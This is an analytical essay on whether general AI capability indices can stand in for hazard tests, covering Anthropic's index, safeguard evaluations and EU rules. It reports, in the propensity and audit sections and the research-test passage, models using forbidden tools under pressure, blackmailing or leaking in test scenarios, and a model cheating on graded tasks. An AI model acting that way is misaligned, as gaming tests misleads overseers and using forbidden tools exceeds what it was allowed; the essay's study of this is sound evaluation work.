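In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is public and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply to use Mythos. A formula that predicts hazard scores from general scores would give nearly the same prediction for both. If Mythos scored 70% on a cyberattack test and Fable scored 10%, the formula would be wrong by about 30 points or more for at least one of them.

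Whether that error matters depends on the decision. The score with safeguards indicates what the public can do with Fable today, but predicting what would happen if the safeguards failed or a thief stole the model requires the score without them. After Fable's first public release, US officials feared that users could get round its safeguards. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions.

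Refusals lower some newer models' scores on SecureBio's biology index, although frontier models are still improving on the tasks they answer. Leaving refused questions out of the score can also bias it. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which a model can answer 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which it can answer 40%. Its true score is 60%, but if it refuses 40 of the hard questions, it will score about 44% with refusals counted as wrong and about 73% with refusals left out. Evaluators avoid this problem by testing a version of the model without safeguards, as AISI did for its cyber ranges.

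*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge and safeguards separately for 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology. It tested hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and resistance with an automated attacker that pressed the model over several turns. It scored harm by how usable the model's answers were once it complied. Rank correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With only 12 models, the 95% interval for even the highest correlation runs from about zero to 0.86.

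Across 41 months of releases, hazardous knowledge rose within every model family, while resistance to the attacker improved in only some. Some of that resistance came from the provider's filters outside the model, which silently blocked up to 78.6% of exchanges. Jin and colleagues use an AI judge only to rank models, because it scored resistance 24 points higher and harm 18 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale.

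### Ability and willingness

A model's hazard score can also differ from its ability because of the choices it makes. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested models' willingness to take a harmful option by making that option easy. It gave 12 models office-style tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or gaining resources). Each task came with a safe tool and a forbidden one, and the instructions said either would do the job. The safe tool always returned an error, and messages put the model under growing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threat to replace it. The score is the share of 5,874 test cases in which the model used the forbidden tool.

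Scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the models acknowledged more than 99% of the time that the tool was off limits. The scores' correlation with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ratings was only about 0.10 in size, and the paper is inconsistent about its direction. More capable models are described as slightly safer in the text but slightly less safe in a figure caption. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from unsafe choices. With 12 models, however, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

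The experiment with tool names is better evidence. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the model's ability, the tool's function and the warning all stayed the same.

Willingness may have a separate common factor. Across eleven of the models, biosecurity and cybersecurity scores correlate at 0.92, so models that misused one kind of tool usually misused the other. The shared test format probably accounts for some of this correlation. Still, a general willingness score might predict these results much better than the general capability score does.

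Filtering training data seems less effective at changing whether a model will comply with harmful requests than at limiting what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful retraining than an unfiltered model, and easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that complying with a harmful request, unlike explaining a laboratory method, doesn't require precise facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

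*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) compared ability and willingness directly in an audit of up to 22 models. Its general score averaged standardised MMLU and GPQA Diamond results, so it measured mostly knowledge. Models with higher scores tended to do better at customer-service tasks (rank correlation +0.60 across 20 models) but to avoid blackmail or leaks less often in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models).

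The second correlation may not hold for other models. When Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40 models, it weakened to −0.16, and among the 19 new models it was +0.07. An earlier correlation between two safety benchmarks also disappeared in a larger sample, going from −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across 18.

The audit also tested whether safety benchmarks help predict behaviour once the knowledge score is known (their incremental validity). They did not significantly improve predictions of task success or blackmail, but the tests had low statistical power. For task success, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if the true value was about 0.62 or more. For blackmail and leaking, power was about 35%, so the tests would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times in three.

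One benchmark, AgentHarm, did add information. It tests whether a model with tools carries out harmful tasks, and its safety scores had a partial correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). The knowledge score alone correlated with that resistance at only +0.08. The partial correlation is partly expected, since AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. But it shows that a specific test can predict a safety outcome that a general score hardly predicts.

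AgentHarm still mixes willingness with ability, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score among the 18 models in the main comparison and was one of the weakest on GPQA. It may have refused more often, or tried and failed. A model that attempts half the harmful tasks and completes 80% of those would get the same score as one that attempts 80% and completes half of those. The first would become more dangerous if someone removed its refusals, and the second if its general ability improved.

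## If a general score predicts well, what are domain-specific tests for?

Developers would still need some hazard tests even if general scores predicted their results almost perfectly. A general score can't show the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous, what still stops it from completing a harmful task, or whether its safeguards work. But it could replace many routine tests, and Anthropic and the European Union already use general measures for part of this work.

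### The case for relying on the general score

Developers already run ordinary benchmarks on every model, so calculating a general score adds almost no cost. Full agentic benchmarks and laboratory trials are far more expensive. Outsiders can also calculate a general score from published results, even if the model's developer runs no hazard tests.

General benchmarks, such as sets of maths problems, don't contain dangerous material, so nobody has to keep them from attackers. But the more closely a test resembles a real attack, the more its questions and answers would help an attacker who got hold of them.

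Averaging over many benchmarks also reduces noise. One of Anthropic's AI research tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June 2026 Anthropic found that earlier runs had used whatever type of processor was available. Rerunning the test on one fixed processor type raised Claude Mythos Preview's result by 43% but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 2%. An error like this could create a large false residual on one test, but it would barely move an index built from dozens of benchmarks.

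A general score can also give earlier warning. If every model scores zero on a hazard test, the test shows no progress until one succeeds, while general scores keep rising. When a hazard test saturates, the general score remains usable as long as someone supplies harder benchmarks.

Despite these advantages, the main objection remains that even a less noisy general score misses domain-specific variance, which can matter more when evaluators compare models of similar ability. The early warning also requires knowing what general score goes with success, which nobody knows until some model succeeds.

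Developers who relied on the general score alone would also stop collecting the evidence that justified relying on it. If a developer found a correlation of 0.95 between general scores and hazard-test results and then stopped running the hazard tests, it could not tell if the correlation later fell to 0.80. If a high general score triggered costly safeguards, developers would have a reason to leave out the benchmarks on which their models do best.

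### A model half a standard deviation short

A worked example shows how good a prediction has to be before it can replace a test. Let r be the correlation between the general score and the hazard test, and let d be how far below the danger threshold the model's predicted score lies, in standard deviations of the hazard test. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model is actually over the threshold is

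$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. With r = 0.90, the typical prediction error is √0.19, or 0.44 standard deviations. A model predicted to fall half a standard deviation short is then 1.15 typical errors below the threshold, and has about a 13% chance of being over it.

| Predicted shortfall, in standard deviations | r = 0.80 | r = 0.90 | r = 0.97 |
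|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 28% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.002% |

Raising the correlation from 0.90 to 0.97 helps a lot when a model's predicted score is half a standard deviation from the threshold, but it doesn't help when the predicted score is at the threshold. The chance that the actual score is above the threshold is then always 50%, because the error is as likely to be positive as negative. A developer's newest model may well be near a threshold, since that is when the developer most wants an answer.

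The 13% is the chance that the model's test score is over the line, and part of that chance comes from noise in the test. If the test has a reliability of 0.90, as in the earlier example, specific variance makes up only 0.09 of the total. The typical error in predicting the model's real skill is then 0.30 standard deviations, and the chance that its real skill is over the line is about 5%. A developer that ignored the noise would overestimate the risk of skipping the test.

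Whether to test also depends on costs. In the next table, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs 1,000 units, adding safeguards costs 50, and running the test costs 5. For simplicity, the test is always right and the safeguards always work. The last three columns give the expected cost of each choice.

| Chance that the model is over the line | Release without testing | Add safeguards without testing | Test, then decide |
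|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 5.1 |
| 2% | 20 | 50 | 6 |
| 13% | 130 | 50 | 11.5 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | 52.5 |

Testing has the lowest expected cost when the chance that a model has the dangerous capability is between about 0.5% and 90%. Below that range, the test costs more than the expected loss it prevents. Above it, the developer may as well add the safeguards immediately. If a miss cost ten times as much, testing would be worthwhile from a chance of about 0.05%. Even a correlation of 0.97 therefore doesn't justify skipping a cheap test on a model half a standard deviation short of the threshold.

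The normal curve is least reliable where mistakes would do the most harm. With r = 0.97, a model whose predicted hazard score is one standard deviation below the line has, under that curve, a 0.002% chance of actually being over it. But suppose one model in fifty has had special training that raises its hazard score one standard deviation above the prediction. Those models would have a 50% chance of being over the line, which would raise the overall chance to about 1%, hundreds of times higher than the curve implies. The correlation across past models would hardly reveal this, because so few of them had the training.

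### What even a perfect correlation leaves out

With a perfect correlation, each general score corresponds to exactly one hazard score, but the correlation doesn't show which hazard scores are dangerous. Moving the danger threshold by 20 points would leave the correlation at 1, but a policy based on the misplaced threshold would trigger too early or too late.

Anthropic's AI research tests show how hard it is to set the threshold. One task is to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of human work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. Anthropic still judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, mainly because staff had used it in their daily work and seen where it failed. The threshold was therefore too low to show that a model could automate research.

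A general score also can't show which part of a harmful task is still difficult for a model. When external testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. It missed the fifth partly because it was short of time, but also because it judged its own ideas poorly and didn't test its hypotheses enough. Knowing whether the next model still has those weaknesses would help predict when models will automate research.

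The results in biology are similar. Anthropic asked experts and non-experts to test how much Claude Mythos 5.1 could help with biological weapons. The model was good at recombining published work, but it rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new. It accepted weak research plans instead of challenging them, sometimes misreported what papers had found, and produced plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

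The next version helped more but didn't remove that obstacle. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan scientific projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A rising general score would be consistent with both findings, but a developer couldn't learn from it that the plans were still impractical.

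A model's general score doesn't show how much risk remains once safeguards are added. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, as are their 5.2 successors. However, Anthropic set Fable 5 to hand over to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when it detects a cyberattack request. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete attacks and Opus 4.8 produced two. Fable 5, the public version, should therefore perform much more like Opus 4.8, as long as nobody gets round the safeguards. Only tests of the safeguards can show how large the difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is in practice.

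### Using both

A developer could use the general score to decide when to run hazard tests, and the hazard tests to check that the general score still predicts well. Under the costs in the example, testing is worthwhile once the chance that a model exceeds the threshold reaches about 0.5%. If the general and hazard scores have a correlation of 0.90, the chance reaches that level when the predicted hazard score is 1.1 standard deviations below the threshold. With a correlation of 0.97, it does so at 0.6 standard deviations. On a hazard test with a standard deviation of 20 points, the developer would therefore start testing when the prediction is 22 points below the threshold with the weaker correlation, or 12 points below with the stronger one.

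The developer should also test a few randomly chosen models further from the threshold. Otherwise it would only have data from models near the threshold, where the narrow range of scores makes a correlation hard to estimate.

A reasonable rule would be to investigate any result that differs from its prediction by more than twice the typical error. Among 50 results, about two would be that far off by chance alone. It makes sense to check first for refusals, software faults and mismatched checkpoints, all of which have produced false residuals in published tests. If none of these explains the gap, the developer has probably found a skill that the general score misses, and needs a more detailed test to identify it.

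Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's internal general index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which is a statistical tie. But on ExploitBench, Anthropic counted 99 complete attacks for Opus 5, a quarter fewer than for Mythos 5. The test has only 41 target weaknesses, so the attacks are not independent and the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, anyone who predicted attack skill from the index alone would have expected Opus 5 to do at least as well as Mythos 5.

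A general score doesn't show which activities to block, and Anthropic matched its safeguards more closely to the domain than to the index. It gave Opus 5 most of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but let the model look for weaknesses in source code so that programmers could secure their own software. In biology, it applied wider safeguards to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than to Opus 5, although all three models score within a point of one another on the index.

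### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its internal index with Mythos Preview in April 2026 to check whether AI was speeding up AI development. The company looked for an upward bend in its models' general scores over time, because automated research should eventually make those scores rise faster. Used this way, the index measures the pace of progress rather than predicting a model's results on AI research tests.

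The question comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to capability thresholds. A model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

Anthropic had previously used a set of research tasks to rule this out, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't automate much research. Mythos Preview passed the human-based thresholds on all but one task, writing a compiler, where it scored 77.2% against a threshold of 90%. The tests could therefore no longer rule out the danger, but they couldn't confirm it either, because success on short tasks with clear answers doesn't show that a model can run a research programme. The model had also found new ways to cheat. On one task it moved the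 work outside the timed part of the program, and on another it trained on the answers the grader would use. Anthropic excluded those runs.

The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, uses the same logistic curve as Epoch AI's index. Anthropic fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It then took each Claude model's score at its best setting, kept only the models that beat all earlier Claude models, and fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

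Most of that range comes from the choice of when the trend breaks. Anthropic later put the old trend at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview at about 5.8 points above it. That lead equals roughly five months of progress at the old rate, compared with about seven months on the Cyber-ECI. The same lead produces a higher ratio of actual to expected growth when the break is placed closer to Mythos Preview. If the break comes six months before Mythos Preview, the expected rise is 6.8 points and the actual rise is 12.6, a ratio of 1.9. If it comes two months before, the expected rise is 2.3 points and the actual rise is 8.1, a ratio of 3.6.

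The ratio therefore depends heavily on one model's score, and that score is uncertain. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The 95% interval for the strongest version of Mythos Preview extends 2.7 points below the central estimate. Subtracting 2.7 points from the jump would lower the ratio in the two-month example from 3.6 to 2.4.

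Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure the model precisely. Few tests or models connected Anthropic's internal data to the public data, so AECI values aren't comparable with ECI values. To check the result, the company removed groups of benchmarks and models, and recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release. The size of the bend varied a lot, but it remained upward.

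*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside critique, suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more for its internal benchmarks than for others, which would inflate the index. It also suggests that Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large model, in which case progress could return to a slower pace with later models.

A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration are easy to confuse with so few models. If a trend is fitted with two lines that must meet at the break, a sudden jump can only appear as a steeper slope. Epoch AI tests for acceleration with a wider set of shapes, including a straight line, a curve, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The separate lines allow the level to jump without the slope changing. For broken lines, Epoch AI penalises every extra break, which makes it harder to mistake one unusual model for a new trend.

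### Where human judgement came in

The slope ratio was above or close to 2, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The ratio can't show what caused the bend, so the company relied on other evidence. Staff who had worked on the main advances said they made them without much help from AI. Anthropic didn't publish the details, and acknowledges that these reports are its most direct evidence and the hardest for outsiders to check.

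The measure also lags. A jump in the index at Mythos Preview reflects research done with earlier models, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up development of the next model. The company would already have been using Mythos Preview for months before that effect appeared in the index.

Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company thinks this less than doubled the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling it would require roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by about 30%. The conclusion depends heavily on the estimated relationship between productivity and progress, which a small survey can't establish.

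In another survey, one of 18 staff thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. With 18 people, one positive answer is consistent with a true share from near zero to 27%. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a similar staff survey provided little information about overall risk because of its size, wording and broad answer categories. METR added that the report's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

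The final decision on Mythos Preview rested mainly on the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. This is reasonable when the tests are saturated, but it gives outsiders little to check. It also makes the decision depend less on the general score, which had at most prompted the question.

### The index in later system cards

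Anthropic kept using the index in later system cards. The values below come from separate refits, so small differences between them mean little. The last column shows the number of AI research tests on which the model did not reach the top human-based threshold.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Research tests not yet passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 1 |
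| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 2 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | not run |

Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher, almost exactly what the old trend of 13.6 points a year would predict. Anthropic interpreted this as a return to the usual rate after a one-off jump with Mythos Preview. If AI had begun to speed up its own development in a compounding way, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but the interval for Mythos 5 is eight points wide, so a moderate acceleration would have been hard to see.

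The intervals also get wider from one model to the next. For Mythos 5.1, the interval is 10.8 points wide, equal to more than nine months of progress at the old rate. A general score can stay useful longer than a single hazard test, but it too becomes imprecise when developers run out of benchmarks that are hard enough. Random subsamples of the existing benchmarks can't fully capture this problem, because all of them lack hard questions.

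Anthropic stopped relying on the research tests for its decision on Mythos Preview and didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. The company said that by August 2026 it had become less confident that the risk was low, partly because the tests were saturated and partly because of early signs of acceleration.

Even after models saturate one set of tests, researchers may be able to build another. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's more recent attempt to measure these skills and warns that measuring them is getting harder.

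By November 2026, outside evaluators disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used far more internal data than the system cards contain, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

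Other reasonable analyses gave different estimates. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR also tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation at the ends of the interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. A threshold of 2 falls within that range, so we can't tell from these data whether Anthropic had crossed it.

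Unreleased models explain part of the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no later change in pace, but the internal models make that explanation much less plausible. People can therefore draw different conclusions from a general score depending on which data they have access to.

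METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed, which Mowshowitz disputes. The disagreement is mainly about what caused the acceleration and how to read the policy, and the index can't settle either question.

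### Compute thresholds and the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses an even simpler general measure. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds.

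The threshold determines which developers have to run hazard tests, much as the general score would in a mixed scheme. The Act also allows for errors in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

Ruan and colleagues found that training compute usually predicts a model's abilities less well than benchmark results do. But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when no benchmark results exist. Refusing questions or performing badly on purpose can also lower a model's benchmark scores, but not its training compute.

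A fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models with a given ability as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach that ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations at first would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below the threshold. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold for this reason. Compute also isn't specific to a domain, so it can't show whether a model needs a biology test more than a cyber test.

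One rule in the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to substituting one measurement for another. It lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must generally also have had the full risk assessment, though the Code exempts some older models. A new model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk.

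To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk. Under the rule, a developer can use this lighter comparison instead of a full evaluation, but only for one risk at a time, and a single general score wouldn't be enough.

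Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 shows why that restriction is useful. If Opus 5 were the reference model, Mythos 5 would pass a comparison based on the AECI, because it scores 161.3 and Opus 5 scores 162.1. It would fail a comparison that included ExploitBench, where it achieved 132 complete attacks and Opus 5 achieved 99, a difference in cyber skill that the AECI doesn't show.

Because scores are noisy, a new model can fail the requirement that every score be no higher than the reference model's even if it is no more capable. If the two models are equally capable, the new one has an even chance of scoring higher on any one test. On five tests with independent errors, it would meet the requirement on all five only about 3% of the time. Allowing its scores to be higher by up to one standard error of the difference raises that to 42%, and allowing two raises it to 89%. A wider margin also lets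 through models that are slightly more capable, so a series of small increases could add up unless the developer keeps comparing new models with the original reference.
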